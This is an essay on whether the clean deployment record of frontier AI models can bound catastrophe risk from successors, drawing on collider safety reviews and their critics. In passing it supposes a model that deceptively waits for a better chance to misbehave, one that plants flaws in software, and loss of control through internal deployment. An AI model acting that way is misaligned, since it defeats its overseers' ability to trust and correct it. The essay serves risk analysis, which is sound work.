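# Can the deployment record of AI models bound the risk of catastrophe from their successors?

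## What a clean safety record would have to show

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their day. Hundreds of millions of people have used them since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and no catastrophe has followed. Some people take this as evidence that more capable models will be safe too, or at least that the danger cannot be very large. Airlines, drug regulators and particle physicists often infer that an event is unlikely because it hasn't happened so far, and sometimes they can calculate how unlikely. Whether anyone can make that calculation for an AI catastrophe depends on what the deployment record contains and how closely the next model resembles the last.

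### Models, deployments and successors

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, developers build such a system by running a very large body of data through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called the model's weights. Developers don't specify the resulting behaviour in advance, and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly, so evidence about safety has to come largely from tests and experience.

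A successor is a later model, more capable than the ones whose record serves as evidence. It need not be bigger, since Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from refinements after initial training and from letting a finished model use more computing power while answering.

Deployment means putting a model to real use. In *Safety Cases*, a guide to arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) include internal deployment, as when a company uses a powerful model to automate its research. They also count more than the model as part of what is deployed. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the terms of use. A deployment track record is whatever people have observed of a model, or a line of models, in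 real use, including which harms did not occur. If Clymer and colleagues are right about what a company deploys, a clean record belongs to the whole arrangement and can't be credited to the same model without its reviewers and procedures.

### How much use there has been

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. CTV News reported in August that OpenAI had passed one billion active users, and put the weekly figure at 900 million in late February. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry of OpenAI said the rise from one billion to 1.2 billion took two months. These figures cover only one company's users.

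The number of users is a poor measure of risk, since one person may ask a single question a week and another may run software agents all day. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reported in 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, or over 900 billion a year. Other companies' software calls OpenAI's models through its APIs. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said these APIs were handling more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, or over 21 trillion a day.

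These totals combine the use of successive models. When OpenAI published the token figure, it credited GPT-5.4 with record engagement, and by the end of September it was presenting GPT-6 Astra. The large record therefore belongs to a family of models, each of which contributed only some months of it.

### The catastrophes at issue

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a severity specified in advance, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They consider an AI system to have caused a catastrophe if the event would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. Much of the argument about future models concerns worse outcomes, either mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

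People could cause such an event on purpose by misusing a model, and the standard worry is that they would use it to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A model might also take harmful actions itself, in pursuit of aims its developers never intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. An accident could also cause such an event if a system fabricates a fact or writes faulty code where a mistake does serious harm, even though neither the user nor the model is aiming at harm. AI agents increase this risk because they act with limited human oversight, which gives people less chance to step in.

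A record of ordinary use is better evidence about misuse than about what a model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that someone assessing misuse need only consider the abilities that humans can draw out of a model, whereas a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human has discovered. They are writing about tests, but the point also applies to deployment, because conversation logs mostly show what people asked for and what they got.

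### Bounds and estimates

A cook cracks 60 eggs from one farm and finds none rotten. If one in twenty of the farm's eggs were rotten, the chance of 60 good eggs in a row would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. Because that is below 5%, the cook can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty of the farm's eggs are rotten.

One in twenty is an upper bound, a figure that the true rate is argued not to exceed. The 95% is the confidence level, and it describes the method. If the true rate were one in twenty or higher, a cook who used this test would wrongly clear the farm less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular farm is below the limit, which the cook could calculate only by starting with some prior belief about farms.

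An estimate, unlike a bound, is a best guess at the rate itself. A cook who knows the trade might guess that one egg in several thousand is rotten, and the 60 good eggs are consistent with that. They are also consistent with a rate of 4%, although a clean run would be less likely at that rate. So it would be a mistake to conclude either that 5% of the eggs are rotten, since that figure is only the upper bound, or that the risk is zero.

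A bound can also be correct but too loose to be useful. Showing only that the chance of mass death is below 5%, for example, would not be reassuring. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable limit, and they recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.

### Five conditions

The cook's reasoning works because several things are true of eggs that nobody bothers to state. For AI models someone has to establish them.

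The record would have to include enough occasions on which the feared event could have happened. A billion requests for recipes add no evidence about the risk of a biological attack, because none of them offers an opportunity for one. But volume still helps. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically and are too rare for testers to find but common enough to appear in deployment. At 900 billion prompts a year, users will enter many inputs that no test team would have tried.

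The detection probability must be high, meaning that somebody would likely have noticed and recorded the event if it had occurred. Nobody would overlook mass death, but investigators could miss a model's part in it, and a failed attempt might leave no public trace. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer can't monitor it, which Bengio and colleagues note makes misuse harder to trace. They also found only limited systematic data on the prevalence of scams and blackmail, even though both are well documented.

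Another assumption is carry-over, meaning that one system's safety record is evidence about the safety of the next. The cook's 60 eggs are weak evidence about a different farm. An AI model's observed abilities can change a good deal even when its weights stay the same. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the supporting software through which a model works, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

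The way people use AI models changes too. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes OpenAI's new Dots as agents that retain context and keep working over time, whereas the deployment record covers almost four years of mostly short conversations. Applying that record to Dots involves a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which evidence was gathered and those to which it is applied.

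Selection must not distort what people observe. Survivors will always find no extinction in their own history, however likely extinction was, which is the purest case of an observer selection effect. Companies also filter the evidence by choosing which models to release and which safeguards to attach, so the public record leaves out whatever they held back.

Last, the argument must be free of error. A flaw in the theory, the risk model or the arithmetic can make a tiny risk figure meaningless. For example, millions of copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a circumstance that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail. An analyst who treats every conversation as independent could therefore arrive at a risk estimate that is far too low.

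### Evidence from weaker systems

Physicists who assessed the safety of particle colliders could point to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that had been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, sometimes in collisions more energetic than any the colliders would produce. The survival of those bodies was evidence that the colliders were safe. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, because the deployed models are weaker than the successors that people worry about.

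Stronger models also can't be studied until someone builds them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect ways of gathering empirical evidence on AI risk typically require building powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one. Waiting for the successor's own record may not help either. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could lead to loss of control before any public release.

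El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, nevertheless draws a reassuring conclusion from the record. The paper goes through the years 2023 to 2025 and finds no case of sustained self-improvement, of autonomous strategic awareness or of lethal misalignment that resisted correction. It concludes that such a long absence calls for a Bayesian update towards scepticism about catastrophe in the near term. (The list describes the models of 2025, and it has aged with them.)

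The general principle is sound. Absence of evidence *is* evidence of absence, to the extent that one would have expected to see something. Let $D$ stand for "the successor is dangerous", $S$ for "the successor is safe" and $C$ for "the record so far is clean". Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(S \mid C)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(C \mid S)}.$$

A clean safety record is stronger evidence that a successor is safe the less likely that record would be if the successor were dangerous. Suppose a safe successor's predecessors would certainly have a clean record. If a dangerous successor's predecessors would have a clean record 50% of the time, observing one halves the odds of danger. If they would have one 99% of the time, observing it lowers the odds by only 1%, and a longer record of the same kind hardly helps.

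For loss of control, a clean record is probably weak evidence about stronger models. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose that risk. If they were right, a clean record was to be expected whether or not a stronger model would be dangerous. The record is more informative about misuse, because attackers already use these models in real operations. Anyone who predicted that the present generation would quickly bring disaster through misuse has to revise that view.

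El Louadi also argues that progress has been smooth. Performance has followed predictable curves, with no sudden break, as developers increased computing power and data across more than six orders of magnitude. This gives some support to the idea that a safety record carries over to later models. But the curves track average performance, and Bengio and colleagues observe that particular capabilities still sometimes emerge unpredictably.

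Knowing why the record is clean would help a great deal. Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, arguments that control measures prevent it from doing so, and arguments that the system is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but would reliably choose not to. If the record is clean because the model lacked the ability, it stops being evidence of safety once a successor has that ability. If monitoring and restrictions kept the record clean, it supports the safety of a more capable model only if those measures still work on that model. Trustworthiness is the property we would most like to extend to successors, but it is also the hardest to infer from a record, because a model that was deliberately waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would have left the same clean record.

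## Natural experiments: how cosmic rays bounded collider risk

Particle physicists have twice tried to use the absence of catastrophes in nature to put a numerical bound on the risk of a global one. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together, and people worried that a collision might destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked for a review, and Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that theory and evidence both excluded a catastrophe. In 2008 the same concern arose at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), whose design energy for protons was seven times that of its nearest rival.

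### The feared events

The fear about RHIC that got the most attention was that it might produce strangelets. Atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists have speculated that matter with a large share of a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet would be a small lump of this matter. If it had negative charge, it would attract a nucleus and absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a strangelet that grew to about 0.3 billionths of a gram would sink to the centre of the Earth and might eventually convert the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

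For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to stop in the surrounding material. A gold collision would have to produce such a lump, and its stable charge would have to be negative. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. (Frank Wilczek, one of the four reviewers, may have set off the scare by comparing strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.)

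In 1999, the reviewers calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be far too weak to form a black hole, with a strength of $10^{-22}$ on a scale where 1 means that a black hole forms. But in 2001, physicists proposed that if space has hidden extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at short distances and the LHC might make a black hole every second (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). These black holes should evaporate almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation, though nobody has observed that radiation.

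Vacuum decay would be worse than either. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of space in a lower-energy state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### From collider energy to cosmic-ray energy

Cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. To compare these with a collider's, physicists use the energy available for making new particles, which they call the centre-of-mass energy. When two protons of 7 TeV each meet head-on at the LHC, all 14 TeV is available (1 TeV is a trillion electronvolts, or 1,000 GeV). When a cosmic-ray proton strikes a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. For a fast proton of energy $E$, the available energy is approximately

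$$E_{\mathrm{cm}} \approx \sqrt{2\,E\,m_p c^2},$$

where $m_p c^2$, the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, is about 0.938 GeV. Setting $E_{\mathrm{cm}}$ to 14,000 GeV gives

$$E \approx \frac{(14{,}000)^2}{2 \times 0.938}\ \text{GeV} \approx 10^{8}\ \text{GeV} = 10^{17}\ \text{eV}.$$

The most energetic cosmic rays reach about $10^{20}$ eV. The available energy grows only as the square root of $E$, so that thousandfold increase in $E$ raises it to about 430 TeV, still about 30 times the LHC's.

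Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated the number of natural collisions above this threshold in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the report of CERN's own safety group. About $5 \times 10^{-14}$ cosmic rays of at least $10^{17}$ eV hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ hits. The LHC would produce about $10^{17}$ proton collisions in each of its two main detectors over its planned life. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and $10^{31}$ across the visible universe.

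In its simplest form, the cosmic-ray argument is that if one LHC programme had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the planet, 100,000 of them would be expected to destroy it ten times over. The chance of finding the planet intact would then be $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%.

The cosmic-ray argument suits vacuum decay particularly well, since a bubble expanding at light speed would spread however fast the colliding particles were moving. Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees and counted about $10^{47}$ collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about $2 \times 10^{11}$ gold collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of $2 \times 10^{-36}$ on the risk over the machine's lifetime. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000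 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so counting only gold-on-gold collisions weakens the bound to $2 \times 10^{-26}$.

Our survival is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because nobody could have lived to record a vacuum decay. Discover reports that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom were unconvinced enough to calculate the odds themselves. The chance that the argument behind such a small figure is wrong may also be larger than the figure itself. Toby Ord and colleagues raised this objection in an abstract that appears in Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009).

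### What the Moon's survival ruled out

The risk from strangelets is harder to bound, because they are most likely to form when heavy nuclei collide, and cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the atmosphere. The Moon has no atmosphere and its surface is rich in iron, yet it has not turned into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues estimated the number of collisions there over five billion years under four sets of conditions. They then divided each total by a million to allow for strangelets that would break up before coming to rest in the lunar soil.

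| Collisions counted | Total on the Moon | After allowing for break-up | Upper bound on risk over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | $10^{28}$ | $10^{22}$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | $10^{23}$ | $10^{17}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | 1 |

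Here "gold" covers every nucleus with more than 70 protons, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator. The Moon's survival gives a bound of one in 50 billion or no bound at all, depending on how closely the natural collisions have to resemble the planned ones. Requiring a closer resemblance makes the inference from natural to planned collisions safer but leaves fewer collisions to count.

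The reviewers declined to say how much risk would be acceptable. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the physicist Arthur Compton set a threshold during the Manhattan Project of three in a million for the chance of setting the Earth on fire. The third row of the table would meet that standard, but the second would not.

Jaffe and colleagues trusted the first row most, for a theoretical reason. Strangelets are cold and fragile, so making one in the heat of a nuclear collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. More energetic collisions are hotter, so strangelets should be rarer at RHIC than at older, lower-energy machines. In a model of how particles clump together, one typical dangerous strangelet would form about once per $10^{46}$ collisions.

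RHIC's data later supported these assumptions. Ellis and colleagues report that collisions of copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, fitted the same thermal model as gold collisions. The particles also emerged with a spread of speeds at least as broad as the 1999 reviewers had assumed.

### The slow-product loophole

The spread of speeds matters because the cosmic-ray argument has a gap. At a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on and their momenta cancel, so whatever they produce may be nearly at rest in the laboratory. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, and the products keep moving at close to the speed of light. A dangerous object produced this way might break up or pass through a planet, whereas the same object from a collider would stay in place and grow.

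The problem with strangelets is that those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon may break up before they stop. In the formula that Jaffe and colleagues used for a typical dangerous strangelet, the chance of coming to rest intact in lunar soil is $e^{-350(\gamma - 1)}$, where the Lorentz factor $\gamma$ equals 1 for an object at rest and rises with speed. The chance is about 17% at a tenth of the speed of light and below 0.1% at a fifth. If collisions made strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, those made on the Moon at RHIC's energy would have a $\gamma$ of about 100. Essentially none would survive, so the Moon would provide no bound.

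Jaffe and colleagues saw no physical reason to expect this. Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that would hold even if it were true, so they looked for a natural equivalent of a collider. In space, two cosmic rays occasionally collide nearly head-on with nearly equal energies. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would come to rest in interstellar gas and end up inside new stars. A strangelet that consumed its star would release about 100 times the energy of a supernova.

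Let $p$ be the probability that one gold collision at RHIC makes a slow strangelet. From the abundance of heavy cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues estimated that ten billion years of collisions in space would leave $10^{-41}p$ strangelets in each cubic centimetre. A star like the Sun gathers its material from about $10^{57}$ cubic centimetres, so it would contain a strangelet with probability $10^{16}p$. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose $2.5 \times 10^{16}p$ stars a year. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that rate by half, so $p$ must be less than $10^{-19}$.

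RHIC would make about $2 \times 10^{10}$ collisions a year, so Dar and colleagues concluded that it could run safely for 500 million years. If stars took far longer than planets to be destroyed, the figure fell to five million years.

This argument has a gap too, because a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It would then decay harmlessly in space but have time at RHIC to stop and start growing. The Moon argument covers this case, because a strangelet made at rest on the Moon would have just as much time. To escape both bounds, a sceptic has to assume both that strangelets emerge only at rest relative to the colliding pair and that their lifetimes fall in this range, which is contrived. Still, Jaffe and colleagues conceded that worst-case reasoning leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit",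 and rested their case mainly on theory.

The bound from supernovae also weakens quickly as energy rises. The LHC's lead collisions would have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold collisions, and cosmic rays that energetic are so rare that Dar and colleagues put the safety margin about 53,000 times lower. Dividing by that factor reduces 500 million years to roughly 9,000, and the worst case of five million to about a century. Treating iron collisions as equivalent to lead ones would make the bound about 100 billion times stronger, but only theory can justify that step.

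### Black holes and dense stars

The Earth's survival under cosmic rays was weaker evidence about black holes, because those made by cosmic rays might escape. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, calls a neutral microscopic black hole "slippery". It would be about a thousandth the size of an atomic nucleus. If a cosmic ray made one, it would shoot through the Earth with only a few glancing collisions, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

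CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on Hawking radiation to make such black holes vanish. A year later, Johnson recounts, William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to emit it, but CERN now needed a safety argument that would hold even if they didn't.

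*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) argues that most black holes from quark collisions would start out with an electric charge. Ordinary electrical drag would stop a charged one made by cosmic rays inside the Earth or, above about 7 TeV, inside the Sun. Since the Earth and Sun have survived, the remaining concern was black holes that were both stable and neutral. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed these, but they assumed they could exist and asked how fast one would grow.

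A black hole can capture matter from beyond its horizon, because its gravity only has to overcome the forces that hold nearby atoms in place. 4gravitons' *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024) describes a simple estimate that is misleading because it assumes the black hole absorbs only what falls through its horizon. Under that assumption, the black hole doesn't even double in size before the stars burn out. The distance from which it can capture matter depends on the extra dimensions. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would last around 100 billion years with eight or more dimensions of space and time, and at least six billion years with seven. With six, the lower limit was only tens of thousands of years.

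For the fast-growing cases they used white dwarfs, dead stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A heavy white dwarf is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole moving at nearly the speed of light. The black hole would then grow about 19,000 times faster than inside the Earth. Even on the unfavourable assumption that every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus, one white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. A black hole growing at the slowest relevant rate would destroy the star within another 80 million years, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

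Only some white dwarfs can serve as evidence, because a strong magnetic field drains energy from a cosmic ray before it lands. Giddings and Mangano listed eight that were heavy, old and weakly magnetised enough, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years, though a different kind of measurement suggested a lower mass for the oldest. Neutron stars are denser still, but their magnetic fields are much stronger, so the two physicists considered neutron stars that orbit a companion. Cosmic rays would hit the companion, and any neutral black holes made there would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. The neutron-star evidence holds only if a substantial share of the cosmic rays are protons, which astronomers had not settled in 2008.

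The Earth calculation and the white dwarf evidence overlap, leaving no dangerous case uncovered. Extra dimensions would make gravity stronger than usual within some distance of a black hole. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is about one or two across), the black hole grows too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the white dwarfs we observe. At each uncertain step, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption that made the LHC look more dangerous, taking the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

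Johnson accuses CERN's safety group of overstating this result. Ellis and colleagues present the Earth's survival as evidence that nature has already run the LHC's experiments here, although Giddings and Mangano had admitted that the Earth might not trap the black holes in question. The criticism is partly fair, but the group's report explains the difference in speed and bases its argument about neutral black holes on dense stars. Johnson also records an objection by the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, still unanswered in 2009, that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might also pass through white dwarfs.

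### Colliders and AI models

Physicists could count the natural collisions relevant to collider risk because they could roughly identify them by energy and type of nucleus. Cosmic rays had also produced 100,000 times as many proton collisions as were planned for the LHC. By contrast, nobody knows how many of the prompts sent to ChatGPT gave a model a chance to cause a catastrophe.

Even if every prompt did, a successor would soon see as much use as the whole existing record. Suppose a trillion uses have passed without disaster. If the true rate were one disaster per trillion uses, a record that clean would still occur 37% of the time, and the next trillion uses would have a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. A record can tightly bound total risk only if it is much longer than the planned use.

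Detection was easier for the physicists too. A star that explodes or disappears is hard to overlook, and Giddings and Mangano had calculated how long the destruction would take, so they knew which stars were old enough to count as evidence. Without such a calculation, an uneventful start is weak evidence of safety. Otto Rössler, an LHC critic whose work Johnson describes, estimated that a black hole might need slightly more than five years to destroy the Earth. Other physicists rejected the estimate, but anyone who believed it had no reason to be reassured by the LHC's first year without incident. The AI deployment record is about four years old, and nobody has made a comparable calculation of how long it would take to notice, for example, a flaw that a model had deliberately planted in widely used software.

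The comparison is least favourable to AI on carry-over, since the AI record comes from weaker systems, while the cosmic-ray record includes collisions more violent than those in colliders. The history of earlier accelerators is a close counterpart to the AI deployment record. Experiments at Brookhaven and CERN had looked for strangelets and found none, and the best searches put the production rate below about one per billion collisions. Jaffe and colleagues said these searches couldn't show RHIC was safe, because they covered too few collisions. At one per billion, RHIC's planned $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions would still have made 200 strangelets. The old data were useful for testing theories of how particles form, and most of those theories implied that strangelets become rarer as energy rises. With AI, one would expect the risk to rise with capability, since a more capable model can do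 more damage.

Physicists can also say roughly where their natural evidence runs out. Peskin points out that collisions above 100 TeV are so rare that we have little experience of them, so a much more powerful collider would need a different safety argument. AI researchers have no scale like collision energy on which to mark where the deployment record stops applying.

MIRI, a research institute that regards AI as a likely cause of human extinction, observes in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) that mature industries don't begin operations until they can guarantee safety at the required level of confidence. Brookhaven and CERN commissioned their reviews before switching on their colliders, and the cosmic-ray evidence already existed, but a new AI model has no deployment record for its developer to consult before release.

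### The search for an AI equivalent of cosmic rays

A natural experiment for AI would need many systems at least as capable as the successors in question, which somebody else had built long enough ago for any disaster to show. Other civilisations are the obvious place to look for such systems.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an argument by Miller and Felton. Astronomers have seen no trace of an alien AI that escaped its makers' control. If civilisations had repeatedly tried and failed to build a friendly AI, some of the failures might have left visible traces, so the absence of traces is evidence that this hasn't happened. This argument has the same form as the white dwarf argument. If a thousand civilisations within view had built powerful AI, and any loss of control would have been visible, then seeing none would put the failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

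But nobody knows whether the number is a thousand or zero. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars where they might have arisen. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that the puzzle disappears once we properly account for uncertainty in the underlying quantities, because being alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe, was never unlikely. If we are alone, the exposure is zero and the silence places no bound on the risk. Miller and Felton raised the possibility that the exposure is zero for another reason, that earlier civilisations found evidence that a friendly AI was too difficult or too dangerous to build and never tried.

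We can be no surer that we would detect an artificial intelligence from another civilisation. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations in which artificial intelligence comes to dominate the Milky Way in most runs, and suggests that such an intelligence would probably ignore biological life or merely study it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives four possible explanations for why no old civilisation seems to have sent durable automated probes into the solar system. One is that the probes are here and we can't detect them, though the paper favours the explanation that no sufficiently old civilisation arose close enough. If a hostile machine civilisation had arrived, there might also be nobody here to report it.

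The silence can also support the opposite conclusion. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) asks whether AI makes advanced civilisations rare, in which case an empty sky would be a warning. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* rejects this kind of pessimism. Self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, since even a 99% failure rate would leave too many survivors, and no such explanation is needed if there was nobody there to begin with. The optimistic reading fails for the same reason, because we would expect an empty sky if nobody else exists, whether or not AI is safe.

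Freitas Groff (2023) considers intelligent species, including humans, as a reference class for AI, but notes that they may be qualitatively different from a superhuman system. The arrival of humans was also not obviously safe for other species. Another reference class consists of threats that people have plausibly alleged could cause human extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological warfare, for which the estimates run from zero to 0.056%. Someone with no better evidence might use those numbers as a starting guess, but they can't serve as an upper bound on AI risk, because the rarity of large asteroid impacts is no evidence about how a more capable model will behave.

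## Errors of reasoning found in the collider reviews

The physicist Adrian Kent criticized how the reviewers had used their numbers. He didn't argue that colliders were likely to destroy the Earth, and he noted that most physicists found the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets convincing. A few years later, a group at Oxford made the more general criticism that a very small risk figure leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Both criticisms apply to any attempt to use a clean record to bound risk.

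### Assumptions behind the bounds

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that data alone never give a bound. Deriving a limit for RHIC from the Moon's survival requires assumptions about which natural collisions resemble the planned ones, how fast strangelets emerge and how easily they break up. Anyone who claims that the risk is below some figure $p_0$ therefore needs the chance that any assumption is wrong to be below $p_0$ too. For the strongest Moon bound, that chance would have to be below about two in 100 billion, in an area of physics where theory was uncertain. Researchers normally ignore an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, since science would slow down if they didn't, but a 1% chance is far too large to ignore when the idea is that an experiment will destroy the planet.

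Jaffe and colleagues wrote that only a "bizarre" spread of strangelet speeds could invalidate the Moon bounds. Kent replied that the bounds could fail whatever the speeds were. If dangerous strangelets come only from collisions between two very heavy nuclei, too few such collisions have happened on the Moon to give any bound. Jaffe and colleagues had calculated this but left it out of their conclusions.

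Dar and colleagues had called their supernova limit "fool-proof", but Kent found several ways it could fail besides the problem of short-lived strangelets. A strangelet drifting through space meets mostly hydrogen, and absorbing hydrogen might make it harmless even if absorbing the heavier nuclei found on Earth would make it grow. The recoil from absorbing hydrogen might also speed a strangelet up until a later collision broke it apart. Kent was playing devil's advocate and didn't claim that any of this was likely. He recommended that any review of a possible disaster have a separate team play that role, since people assembling a case for safety are badly placed to look for flaws in it.

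### A weak bound presented as proof of safety

In a second paper, Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to the claim by Dar and colleagues that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Their bound was equivalent to two chances in a billion per year. If the true risk were at that limit, the expected number of disasters over 500 million years would be

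$$2 \times 10^{-9} \times 5 \times 10^{8} = 1,$$

and the chance of at least one would be $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%. So 500 million years is roughly how long RHIC could run before the bound allowed the Earth's destruction to become more likely than not. It is a reason to think that disaster is unlikely in the first decade, which is a much weaker claim.

The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. It gave three bounds based on the Moon, and said that the weaker two, about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers improved the calculation by a factor of ten and stopped describing any of the bounds as comfortable. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

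Kent later guessed that good physicists had made this mistake because the Moon's survival is such strong evidence against a near-certain disaster. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made 10,000 or more dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be about $e^{-10{,}000}$. But someone arguing for safety also has to rule out a small chance of disaster, and the exponent shrinks in proportion to that chance. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, one would expect a single dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and the Moon would survive with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The same mistake is easy to make with a clean AI record, which rules out frequent catastrophes far more firmly than rare ones.

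Kent's rule for avoiding the mistake is to treat a bound as if it were the true risk. If people wouldn't go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly $p_0$, then a proof that it is no greater than $p_0$ isn't enough reassurance by itself. It might still help as part of a larger case. (The true risk may well be zero, and Kent thought that current theory implied it was.)

### Expected deaths and acceptable risk

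A risk of two in 100 million sounds negligible, and Kent notes that it is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. The difference is in how many people would die. With a world population of about six billion, the expected number of deaths at the main bound from Dar and colleagues is

$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120.$$

The expected number of deaths is 60,000 at the weakest Moon bound in the revised review, $10^{-5}$. It falls below one only at the strongest Moon bound, $2 \times 10^{-11}$, where it is 0.12.

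The figure of 120 deaths is an expected value, since either everyone dies or nobody does. Kent justifies using it by arguing that people are generally averse to risk, and that killing $N$ people is at least $N$ times as bad as killing one. On those premises, a two in 100 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people. No government would have approved RHIC if a radiation hazard were sure to kill 120 members of the public. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That objection is weak without a reason to treat a large loss as less than the sum of its parts.

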